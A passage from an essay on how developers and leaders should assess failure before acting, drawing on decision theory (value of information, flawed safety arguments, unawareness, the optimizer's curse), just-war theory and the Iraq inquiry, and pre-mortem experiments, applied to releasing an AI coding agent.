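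Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. A clock has 60 unmarked positions, and a glance can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Likewise, if the hand is at an even position, two of the three are odd. Suppose someone can pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if she correctly guesses whether the position is odd or even. She should refuse before looking. After looking, she will think the wrong answer twice as likely as the right one, so she will buy the ticket and lose every time. The example depends on the disputed claim that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is, and few launch decisions will resemble it. Ahmed and Salow's alternative to Good's rule, "make your act depend on the answer to a question", is more useful. A developer could follow it by deciding, before the analysis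 begins, which findings would stop the launch.

### A developer that bears only part of the harm

The −100 in the example includes harm to customers and bystanders. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit of a sound release but bears only 10 of the 100 in harm from a flawed one. After an alarm, its own expected value from releasing is:

(0.76 × 10) − (0.24 × 10) = 5.2

So the developer releases, although the release is worth −16.4 for everyone combined. The developer can understand the analysis, accept that the chance of a flaw is 24%, and still expect to gain from releasing.

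If the developer bears harm L, it should hold the release after an alarm when 0.24 × L is greater than 0.76 × 10, or when L is above about 32. In this example, that is roughly a third of the harm.

A developer that bears more than 32 of the 100 may still do too little analysis. One that bears 40 would hold the release after an alarm, but the analysis is worth only 0.25 to it, compared with 2.05 to everyone. If the analysis costs 1, the developer won't do it voluntarily. Requiring the analysis would be enough to change the outcome, because the developer would act on an alarm without any further rule. Below 32, requiring only the analysis would not change the release decision, unless the law also makes the developer pay for more of the harm or forbids release after an alarm.

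The outlook is better if the developer can repair the model cheaply. The developer that bears only 10 prefers releasing now (5.2) to cancelling (0), but it would prefer a repaired model worth 8 to either. A requirement could therefore lead to many small fixes and very few cancelled launches. Executives may also care about the public for its own sake, which affects the calculation in the same way as bearing more of the harm. Rivals also affect the calculation, because holding a model back may no longer keep a similar one off the market.

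### The safety argument may be wrong

A safety case often ends with a probability, such as the one in 2,000 for the coding agent. That figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

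A risk report can give only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Her total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

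The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of lithium-7.

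The paper's main test case is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk itself. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The laboratory did not have their corrected estimate when it started the collider, but the estimate turned out to be even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

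*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes at the larger collider at CERN in Geneva. It is hard to imagine an argument reliable enough to justify taking that number at face value.

The formula gives a fairly practical test for the coding agent. The estimated risk was one in 2,000 if the safeguards fail independently, but one in 250 if wrong labels can defeat both. The agent therefore meets its limit of one in 1,000 only if the chance of that shared weakness is below about 15%. Even a reviewer who can't tell whether that chance is 5% or 10% may well be able to tell whether it is under 15%.

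The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. It would barely affect the 5% in the release example, because a one in a thousand chance that the estimate is worthless would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When a report gives a risk of one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher, which answers the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk.

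Some critics worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but helps less with a new AI model, because people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible. The argument's weakest point is P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate, so opponents of a launch can choose a high value and supporters a low one.

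A second, independent argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, both fail only one time in a million. The CERN safety analysis took a similar approach, arguing first that black holes would decay, and then that if they didn't, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues also recommend pitting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against one that tries to assess it objectively. AI developers may find independence hard to achieve, because two arguments that use the same tests can fail for the same reason.

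### Failures that nobody can list

Every calculation so far has assumed a complete list of what might happen, which people often lack. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but did not imagine a link between them, so assigning probabilities more carefully would not have helped.

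Unlike ordinary learning, which removes possibilities from the list, a discovery like this adds one. Karni and Vierø propose that a person who adds a possibility should reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so that their ratios don't change. Suppose the coding agent's team thinks the first serious incident will be either a deleted database (80%) or a break-in (20%). A pre-mortem then raises the possibility of leaked source code, and the team gives it 10%. Under the rule, the other two fall to 72% and 18%, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

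Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If the leak would come from instructions an attacker hides in a file, thinking about it may make the team realise how easy hidden instructions are to plant. The team should then raise the probability of a break-in relative to that of a deletion. This objection seems right, and it makes failure analysis more valuable than the number of new entries suggests, since one new entry may change the probabilities of several old ones.

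A decision-maker can also allow for surprises. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above" and gives it its own value. Its example is a choice between an established medicine and a newly approved one that did better in tests, where either may have long-term side effects that nobody has foreseen. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson) adds a column headed "??" to the table of outcomes. Its main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer the plan in every scenario she can describe and still reject it, because the "??" column is likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the rest.

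The same column can go into the release example. After a clean report, releasing is worth about 7.5. If the developer allows a 5% chance of an outcome it hasn't thought of, holding is better only if it expects that outcome to be worse than about −142 on average. At a 1% chance, the threshold is about −740.

These figures are partly arbitrary, and a person who wants to block a launch can always make the column worse. Steele and Stefánsson think past experience, such as a record of unpleasant surprises from new technologies, can constrain the estimate. In Shebl and colleagues' study, nine of the 22 incidents on record were of types the hospital teams had not listed, which gives a rough idea of how large the column can be. But the record can be mixed. In Australia, a moth released in the 1920s destroyed an invasive cactus as planned, while some other species brought in to control pests turned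 out less well.

Failure analysis moves entries out of the unlabelled column, but it doesn't necessarily make the column smaller. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer places to discover, whereas discovering atoms raised questions nobody had known to ask. A team whose pre-mortem turns up fifteen failures it had never considered has some reason to suspect there are more.

### The plan that looks best is probably overrated

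Developers usually choose among several launch plans, with different customers, safeguards and dates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the plan with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. A plan can have the highest estimate because it is good or because it was overestimated, and picking the highest selects for both.

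The effect can be large. Suppose three plans are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the three estimates will average about 4.2, close to the 4.5 that made releasing blind look attractive at the start of this section. This happens even if nobody on the team is dishonest or unusually hopeful. A developer that tests many versions of a model and launches the one with the best safety score can overestimate its safety in the same way.

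Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) reports that an error in their simulation gave wrong figures for expected disappointment in some cases, though the general pattern held.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar plans, and to pull noisier estimates further. If the errors are about as large as the real differences between plans, the developer should move each estimate halfway to the average. If the group averages 0, a plan estimated at 4.5 is then worth about 2.25. The right group is hard to find, because a developer with a new kind of model has few similar launches to compare.

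A company can also avoid this bias by having a new team estimate the chosen plan's risks from scratch, because that team's errors didn't influence the choice. This is a reason to analyse failure again after choosing a plan, even if the company compared the risks of every plan earlier. A related problem, the unilateralist's curse, can arise when several developers judge similar models separately, because the most optimistic developer may release first.

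### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

People who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on what would make a plan go wrong. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making for long-range problems such as water supply and climate policy. They start with a proposed plan and test it on a computer under a very large number of assumptions about the future, looking for the combinations in which it does badly. They then change the plan to deal with those combinations and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably across many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

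We can do a small version of this with the release example. The plan is to run the failure analysis and release unless the analysis raises an alarm. The table shows, for different levels of harm, how likely a flaw must be before this plan does worse than holding the release.

| Harm from a flawed release | Plan does worse than holding if the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 10% |
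| 500 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% |

If the harm is about 100, colleagues who put the chance of a flaw at 3% and 12% don't need to agree, because the plan is better than holding at either figure. If the harm could be 500, the plan is worse than holding even at the original 5%. The developer might then start with a small group of customers, so that a flaw could do less damage before anyone noticed it. The search has shifted the discussion from the probability of a flaw to ways of limiting the worst case, which engineers can act on.

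Critics can object that the approach still depends on probabilities. Almost any release fails under some assumptions, so somebody has to decide whether a harm of 500 is realistic enough to worry about, and that is a judgement of likelihood even if nobody writes down a number. Whoever sets the ranges can largely determine the result. The analysis is also biased towards holding the release unless analysts examine how holding could go wrong as carefully as they examine how releasing could.

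The method also needs a model that can predict what happens under each set of assumptions. Steele and Stefánsson describe how computers can sort millions of scenarios into a few groups that people can understand, but only where a rich predictive model exists. A developer about to release a new kind of agent has much less to build such a model from than water planners, who have long records of rainfall and demand. Steele and Stefánsson regard scenario methods as a way to cover the range of possibilities well enough that later discoveries only fill in details. This can fail if a discovery changes how the options compare or lies outside the range.

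## Just-war theory: the duty to weigh the prospect of success

*Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars* (Neilsen, 2023) lists the conditions that a state must meet under just-war theory before it may go to war. The state needs a just cause, such as defending itself against invasion. A legitimate authority must make the decision to fight, and must do so with the right intention. War must be the last resort, and its harm must not be out of proportion to the good it does. The state must also have a reasonable prospect of success, meaning a reasonable chance of achieving its just aim. This last condition is a natural starting point for arguing that leaders have a duty to consider failure before they act.

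### The condition and its neighbours

Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, who shaped the Christian tradition of just war, did not require a prospect of success. According to Political Theology's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War*, the Spanish theologians Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez introduced the condition during the Renaissance to stop just wars from becoming long, vengeful and futile. International law does not include it, so a state may defend itself against an armed attack even if it will probably lose.

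*Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, by Eckert, argues that a state with no realistic chance of winning a war is both imprudent and unjust to fight it. Fighting is imprudent because it brings destruction on the state's own people, and unjust because it kills people in the other state without achieving anything that could make up for their deaths.

Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treats the prospect-of-success condition as part of proportionality. Suppose a war would kill 10,000 people and would save 50,000 if it succeeded. With a 10% chance of success, it would save 5,000 people on average, half as many as it would kill. At 20%, the two numbers would be equal, but Hurka gives more weight to harms that an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces, so the chance would have to be higher. If the war could save a million people, a much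 lower chance might be enough. This is one reason the condition has no fixed minimum probability.

The requirement that war be a last resort also depends on the prospect of success. A state must use peaceful means if they would achieve its aim, but its leaders can't know whether war is the least harmful way to achieve that aim without some idea of whether war would achieve it.

### An argument for a duty to consider failure

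The argument has three premises:

1. Going to war gravely harms people who have done nothing to deserve it.
2. A leader may cause such harm only if she can reasonably expect it to bring about a good that justifies it.
3. She cannot reasonably expect that good unless she has asked how the war could fail.

Therefore, she must ask how the war could fail before she starts it.

Eckert's argument supports the first two premises and part of the third, since a state can't apply the condition without assessing its own strength and its enemy's. The argument doesn't extend to the broader duty to ask how the whole plan could fail, which matters because an army can win every battle and still not achieve what the war was for.

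Someone could object to the first premise that when a country is invaded, the invader causes the harm. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, discusses a case that challenges this objection. An aggressor threatens to invade but will kill nobody if its victim hands over its territory. If the victim fights, people will die who would otherwise have lived. Lang thinks the aggressor is to blame for making the threat, but that the victim's government still has to decide whether the deaths that would result from resistance are acceptable. They may well be, since a state prepared to slaughter people has given them little reason to trust its promises, and permanent domination may be bad enough to justify fighting to the death.

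### Fighting that seems right but cannot succeed

The second premise has more serious counterexamples. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, imagines an attacker who is slowly killing an innocent victim. She cannot save herself or protect anyone else in future, but she can scratch his arm. Husak expects nearly everyone to think at first that scratching him is permissible, although it seems to achieve nothing.

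Some philosophers answer that resistance achieves something even when it cannot save the victim's life, because it defends her honour. This is plausible for the scratch, which hurts only the attacker. But a leader who fought a hopeless war for the nation's honour would be sacrificing other people's lives for it. Neilsen quotes the philosopher Helen Frowe, who holds that even an individual should not resist when resistance is probably futile and exposes bystanders to serious harm.

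*Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (Uniacke, 2014) attributes the difference between a person and a state to political authority and responsibility. People may defend themselves even when the odds are poor, but a government decides for others. Lang similarly argues that a government should not sacrifice soldiers for no discernible gain, because they fight under orders and their lives are worth as much as anyone else's. Civilians will die too, especially if the invader ignores the rules of war.

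Ukraine is the hardest real case. When Russia invaded in February 2022, most analysts expected it to win quickly, and experts thought Kyiv would fall within a week. Neilsen points out that under a strict version of the condition, Ukraine should not have fought. "Revisionists", who judge war by the same moral standards as violence between individuals, hold this strict version. Traditionalists treat the prospect of success as a consideration for leaders, which a strong enough cause can override.

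Neilsen suggests either broadening the meaning of success or dropping the condition. A weaker state might succeed by damaging the invader enough to deter other invasions, by keeping most of its independence, or by forcing a stalemate. Perhaps the people who will suffer in the war are entitled to decide for themselves whether to fight. Neilsen still thinks it abhorrent to order soldiers into attacks that are bound to fail, as Allied commanders did at the Nek in Gallipoli during the First World War.

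The case of Ukraine shows that "success" can't just mean military victory. But a leader may or may not expect a war to achieve deterrence or independence, so the premise still holds if "success" includes these goods. The leader should then say which good the war is meant to achieve before it begins because otherwise, as Neilsen acknowledges, people could call almost any outcome a success afterwards. A government that fights to deter future invasions should also ask how deterrence could fail, and remember that its conscripts and children did not volunteer.

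### Whether anyone can estimate the odds

In 2024, the political scientist Valerie Morkevičius proposed that it may be time to abandon the prospect-of-success condition. Morkevičius argues that nobody knows enough about what determines the outcome and length of wars, and that estimating the odds takes military and political knowledge that few theorists have. A scientific-sounding test may therefore distort a matter of judgement. Morkevičius also objects that the condition favours powerful states, because it makes weaker ones look wrong to defend themselves.

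History gives this objection some force. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, points out that leaders have regularly overestimated their chances of victory, and that in 2022 many experts underestimated Ukraine's. In Vietnam, American decision-makers had plenty of data, including counts of enemy dead, but misjudged how long their opponents would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory over the Gaddafi government was never in doubt, but an accurate forecast of the fighting would have been little help with the political collapse that followed or the slave markets that eventually appeared on the coast.

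Renic's main concern is AI systems that advise leaders on whether to use force. Such systems can process more data than people can and don't panic or want revenge, but past wars are poor training data for calculating the odds of success because success meant something different in each, and morale and luck are hard to measure. Renic fears that a calculated probability would give leaders false confidence and discourage them from asking what kind of peace they want and how much they should sacrifice for it. Renic argues mostly from history. As evidence of how people respond to AI systems, Renic cites a news report that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds checking each target marked by a system called Lavender. The report is alarming, but it concerns the choice of targets during a war rather than the decision to start one.

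Defenders of the condition have tried to make it more usable. One proposal would replace "hope" or "chance" of success with "probability", demand better evidence for it, and count as success morally defensible aims that a state can achieve without military victory. It would also require leaders to accept moral responsibility for the costs if the war fails. This standard is better than a vague hope of winning, but it doesn't explain how to estimate the probability.

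The difficulty of estimating odds is a much stronger objection to a numerical threshold than to asking how a war could fail. NATO governments did not need to estimate the probability of success to ask who would run Libya after Gaddafi. If Hurka is right, leaders would have to ask such questions even if the success condition were abandoned, because proportionality would still require them to compare the harm with the good they expect. Renic's argument for leaving time for legal, moral and political deliberation, even at some loss of efficiency, supports this kind of inquiry. But it also gives reason for caution, because a leader could treat a completed risk table as permission to go ahead, just as she could a computer's estimate.

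The third premise needs some exceptions. A government whose cities are already under attack can't hold a long review before it responds. A leader can rely on advisers who have examined the plan if she has good reason to trust their work. And if no answer could change what she ought to do, the inquiry has no value of information, although she will rarely know that before asking.

### A leader who did not ask but was lucky

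Whether an act is permissible can depend on the facts or on the evidence available to the person who acts. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, gives the example of a commander with two plans for achieving the same objective. The evidence suggests that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred, and the objective is important enough to justify ten deaths but not a hundred. The commander chooses A, but for reasons nobody could have discovered, A kills a hundred civilians and B would have killed ten. Choosing A was permissible given the evidence but impermissible given the facts.

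Philosophers disagree about whether war should be judged by the facts or by the available evidence. According to *Last Resort and Proportionality*, it must "empirically" be the case that military action has a reasonable prospect of success, which seems to make the facts decisive. Strawser (2023), in *A Defense of Revisionist Just War Theory*, applies an evidence-relative account of defensive harm to war. Chapa thinks the evidence is the right basis for judging whether the commander is to blame, and the facts for judging how the harms and benefits turned out. But facts can't guide a decision if nobody knows them when it is made.

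A leader who starts a war without asking how it could fail, then wins quickly with few deaths, is the reverse of Chapa's unlucky commander. Judged by the facts, the war may have been permissible. If an inquiry would have shown that disaster was likely, starting the war was wrong given the evidence she could have had, and the good outcome was luck. If it would have shown good prospects, the war was justified on that evidence, but she still did wrong by exposing thousands of people to the risk of a pointless death without checking. A surgeon who operates without reading the patient's notes does a similar wrong, even if the patient recovers.

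This verdict extends Chapa's distinction to a case Chapa does not discuss, and it requires "the evidence" to include what a leader could reasonably have found out. Otherwise she could make a war permissible by avoiding bad news. Chapa also argues that an army has a moral obligation to improve its commanders' predictions where it can. A commander may be unable to learn anything more at the moment of decision, but the army could have provided better training and information beforehand.

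### What British leaders knew before Iraq

Britain joined the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. By the time its combat forces left in 2009, more than 100,000 Iraqis had died in the war, along with nearly 4,500 Americans and 179 British troops, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The official Iraq Inquiry, led by John Chilcot, found that ministers and senior officials never commissioned a systematic evaluation of the options and their risks. It listed five occasions between July 2002 and March 2003 when one would have been appropriate, and found no sign of a formal risk analysis at any of them.

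But many people had foreseen how the war could fail. In September 2002 the British ambassador in Washington warned the prime minister, Tony Blair, that Iraq would probably make pacifying Afghanistan "look like child's play". In November, the defence secretary's office warned that a badly handled aftermath could make the intervention a "net failure". Blair told President Bush in January 2003 that the biggest risk was fighting among Iraqis. He later told the Inquiry that they could not have known at the time that the aftermath would be the hard part, but the Inquiry concluded that foreseeing this had not required hindsight.

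The warnings didn't lead to a plan. Officials and a senior commander raised the need to prepare for the worst case at least three times in March 2003, but the Inquiry found no evidence that any department took responsibility for doing so. Important military papers did not routinely reach everyone who needed them. The government never formally considered making British participation conditional on a satisfactory postwar plan. When Blair described his vision for Iraq to Parliament on 18 March, nobody had assessed whether it was achievable.

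The Cabinet also lacked information about the legal risk. On 7 March the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Blair that the safest course was to get another United Nations resolution, and that a court might well decide the war needed one. A week later he concluded that, on the better view, the war would be lawful without one. When the Cabinet met on 17 March, ministers received a short statement of the government's legal position, without the arguments on the other side. The Inquiry found that the Cabinet was not misled but should have known about the uncertainty.

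Blair knew about the danger but had no adequate basis for expecting Britain to avoid it, so a duty to consider failure has to involve more than thinking of possible failures. It is less clear what a proper analysis would have changed. In *Chilcot Iraq War Report Extracts* (2016), the Inquiry suggests only that more formal discussion among ministers could have brought some of the broader dangers to light. Blair already knew about many of them, so a formal analysis might have been more likely to change the timing or terms of British participation than to keep Britain out of the war.

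The Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for officials who plan military operations, draws on the lessons of the Inquiry. Its ten-point "Chilcot Checklist" covers whether anyone outside the team has challenged the assumptions, whether ministers have clear information about risks, and who is responsible for what. The handbook says officials should also consider doing nothing, and ask whether an operation with no reasonable prospect of success is the right thing to do. It recommends red-teaming, wargames and pre-mortems, and makes it a duty to challenge a plan that seems to be going wrong. The handbook is guidance, and warns against following it slavishly.

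In *PACAC Chilcot Challenge 1st response* (2018), the government assured a parliamentary committee that it was now "inconceivable" for ministers to make a premeditated decision to commit combat troops without a full discussion based on papers that departments had stress-tested. *Back to the Future*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, applied the checklist to a proposal to send British troops to Ukraine and concluded that the mission must not go ahead. The checklist can therefore support a "no", though a commentator can reach that answer more easily than a prime minister who has already promised support to an ally.

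### Preparing justly for war

Some work to prevent failure has to happen long before a leader decides whether to fight. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that states have a duty to prepare for war in ways that reduce the risk of starting or fighting one unjustly. They apply this duty to weapons that use AI in targeting, for example to recognise objects or identify targets. Such weapons can fail outside the conditions they were designed for, and their operators may not be able to tell why.

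A state must therefore test these weapons rigorously and check that they can comply with international law before it deploys them. Regan and Davidovic want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, with some tests repeated whenever the military uses it in a new environment. Testers should also ask whether a person or some other alternative would do part of the job better. Since nobody can test every situation, engineers should try to make any failure harmless. The military might also introduce a weapon gradually, with only some of its functions switched on.

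A state also has to consider how its rivals will react. If its new weapons make other states feel less safe, those states may rush to deploy their own without enough testing. AI increases this risk because rivals can't see a weapon's software from outside and may assume the worst. Regan and Davidovic recommend that states avoid boasting of a decisive advantage, commit publicly to testing, and share information about how they test. They admit that sharing could help an adversary build more effective weapons, and they leave each state to weigh that risk against the danger of an adversary deploying unreliable ones.

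### From war to an AI release

These philosophers write about war, so applying their arguments to a commercial AI release extends those arguments to a new setting. Regan and Davidovic come closest to that setting, because deploying a weapon is a kind of release.

The comparison works well for people who never agreed to the risk. If a coding agent deletes a hospital's records, patients who didn't choose the agent suffer. Uniacke's argument about political authority doesn't transfer directly, since a company has no such authority over the public. But it would be odd if a company therefore had less of a duty than an elected government, since the people it endangers can't vote it out. Some releases are also about as hard to reverse as a war, particularly when the developer publishes the weights.

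However, a war is certain to kill people, whereas most releases will not. For AI, the first premise would have to be about exposing people to a risk of grave harm, and the duty would depend on the size of that risk, so a developer planning a minor update to a chatbot would have little to examine. Proportionality is also a closer match for AI than the prospect of success, because a war fails if it doesn't achieve its aim, but a model can do everything its developer hoped for and still help someone build a weapon. Last resort has no obvious counterpart, because nobody expects a developer to try everything else before launching a product.

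The biggest difference between a developer and a country under attack is that the developer usually has no aggressor to resist. Ukraine could justifiably fight against poor odds because the alternative was subjugation, whereas a developer that holds back a model loses revenue and makes its customers wait. The developer can also usually delay a launch by a few weeks, so the exception for emergencies will seldom apply. Both differences make its duty to ask about failure stronger.

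A developer might argue that it has to release its model first because a careless rival is the aggressor. An army can stop an invasion, but releasing one model does not usually stop a rival from releasing another. The argument is more convincing when the model would help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. The developer would then need to ask how that plan could fail, including whether defenders could fix the flaws before attackers used the same model to find them.

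## Experiments on imagining that a plan has failed

Psychologists ask some people to imagine that a plan has failed, give others a different exercise, and compare the groups afterwards. No such comparison is possible for the months before the Iraq war, so nobody knows how much a proper failure analysis would have changed. The experiments are few and mostly small. Most measure how many problems people list or how confident they feel, and only a couple measure what people do next.

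### Where the 30% figure comes from

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events that some participants treated as certain and others as possible. Collins reports in *The premortem* that participants who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons. People who recommend pre-mortems often use this number to say that the exercise makes a team 30% better at identifying why a project will fail, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

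Klein's 2007 article turned this into a claim about accuracy. It reported that, in the experiment, imagining that an outcome has already happened made people 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it. The study did not show this, as Collins points out. Other works repeat the mistake, including *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who build AI systems. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, drops the word "correctly" but still describes the result as a greater ability to identify risks.

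Suppose an engineer would normally list ten ways the coding agent's launch could fail, six of them realistic. If Klein's version were right, a pre-mortem would help her find about eight realistic ones. The original finding suggests only that she would list 13 in total. If the three extra entries were far-fetched, the realistic share would fall from 60% to 46%.

Mitchell and colleagues also separated two parts of a pre-mortem, placing the event in the past and treating it as certain. Placing it in the past made little difference, but treating it as certain mattered and also led people to give more specific episodes as reasons. For the coding agent, that might mean writing "a customer copied the administrator login from our setup guide" instead of "permissions are too loose", which is harder to act on. A facilitator can therefore probably skip asking the team to imagine that the launch is already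 over and just tell them, "This launch will fail. Why?"

The size of any gain also depends on what the pre-mortem is compared with. In an experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a pre-mortem or an exercise about the worst case. The two exercises did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced, but they drew attention to different kinds of problem. In another experiment there, 82 people evaluated a more complex, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case exercise. A company that already asks its engineers to describe the worst case may gain little from switching to pre-mortems.

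### Whether the extra risks are realistic

In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop made the most direct attempt to test whether a pre-mortem produces a better list of risks. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

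A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and recommended better changes to the plan. Because the plan came from a real case, the panel could check the lists against serious risks that the original planners had missed. The pre-mortem teams were also better at finding those.

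This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can improve a list as well as lengthen it, and the participants were professionals. But the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were only 17 to 25 teams. Brainstorming is also a fairly weak comparison. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites earlier research that found that groups who brainstorm together produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone. In Klein's procedure, everyone writes silently before anyone speaks, which may account for some of the benefit. A fairer test would give the comparison teams the same amount of time to write silent answers to the question "What could go wrong?"

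EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems that professionals held on real projects over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. The sessions lasted about three hours on average and produced 11 to 60 risks each, with an average of 32. Project teams later reviewed their work activity by activity and compiled formal risk registers. Of the 425 risks in those registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems.

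That percentage overstates the pre-mortem's advantage, because the pre-mortem came first and got credit for obvious risks that any method would have found. The later reviews still added 112 risks, and about the same proportion of these were serious. Many of the pre-mortem's entries also seem never to have reached a risk register. EFCOG examined 19 projects that had reached the register stage, and project sessions produced 34 risks on average. If the 425 risks came from those 19 projects, about half of the original entries were left out. Some were probably duplicates, but a company that counts entries would overestimate what it has learned.

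### Lower confidence, at least for a while

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested whether a pre-mortem makes people less sure of a plan. They gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu and assigned them to five conditions, including doing a pre-mortem, listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and writing a critique. According to Collins, confidence fell about twice as far after the pre-mortem as after either kind of list. Since the students who listed only cons were also looking for faults, this suggests that assuming failure has an effect beyond directing attention to weaknesses.

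Keysor and colleagues found a similar effect with a much less dramatic plan. They asked 53 students to imagine that, after a possible security breach at their university, they had five days to change their email passwords. The students rated their confidence in their plan from 0 to 100, before and after one of three exercises. One group did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined complete failure, another imagined complete success, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the pre-mortem group, the only one that differed from the control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers detected no difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group, but the sample was too small to show that the two work equally well.

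A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident beforehand. Suppose an executive is 90% sure that a launch will go well, and a pre-mortem reduces this to 80%. Her new estimate is more accurate if about three-quarters of similar launches go well, but less accurate if 95% do. The flu and password experiments don't show whether participants' estimates became more accurate, because nobody carried out the plans.

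Evidence suggests that executives are often too confident. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked chief financial officers for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain future stock market returns, but only 33% of the ranges did. This supports more caution in general, but doesn't show that a pre-mortem reduces confidence by the right amount or in the right cases. An exercise that made executives equally nervous about every launch would not help them decide which ones to stop.

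In the second stage of the flu experiment, the students thought of solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence then rose most in the pre-mortem group. This is reasonable if the solutions work, but the students had only written them down. A release team could make the same mistake if it writes "add a night shift" next to the unanswered alerts and feels reassured before it has hired anyone. Executives should probably judge the risk again after engineers have made and tested the changes.

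Another way to avoid a one-sided exercise is to imagine being wrong in both directions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on forecasting by language models, includes a pre-mortem prompt in which the model imagines that the consensus forecast was too high and explains what went wrong, then does the same for a forecast that was too low. A release team could likewise imagine that the launch was a disaster, and then that the company held back a safe product for a year while its customers suffered attacks that the product would have prevented.

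### Considering the opposite

The pre-mortem resembles considering the opposite, an older and better-studied technique. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty and gave them research on whether it deters murder. People usually find flaws in studies that contradict their views and accept those that agree with them, and telling the students to be fair and unbiased did nothing to stop this. Other students had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, which largely removed the bias.

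This suggests that a company policy telling executives to weigh the risks of a launch objectively may have no effect, because they probably think they already do. The policy should instead give them a specific question to answer, such as how they would have judged a test if it had produced an alarming result rather than a clean one.

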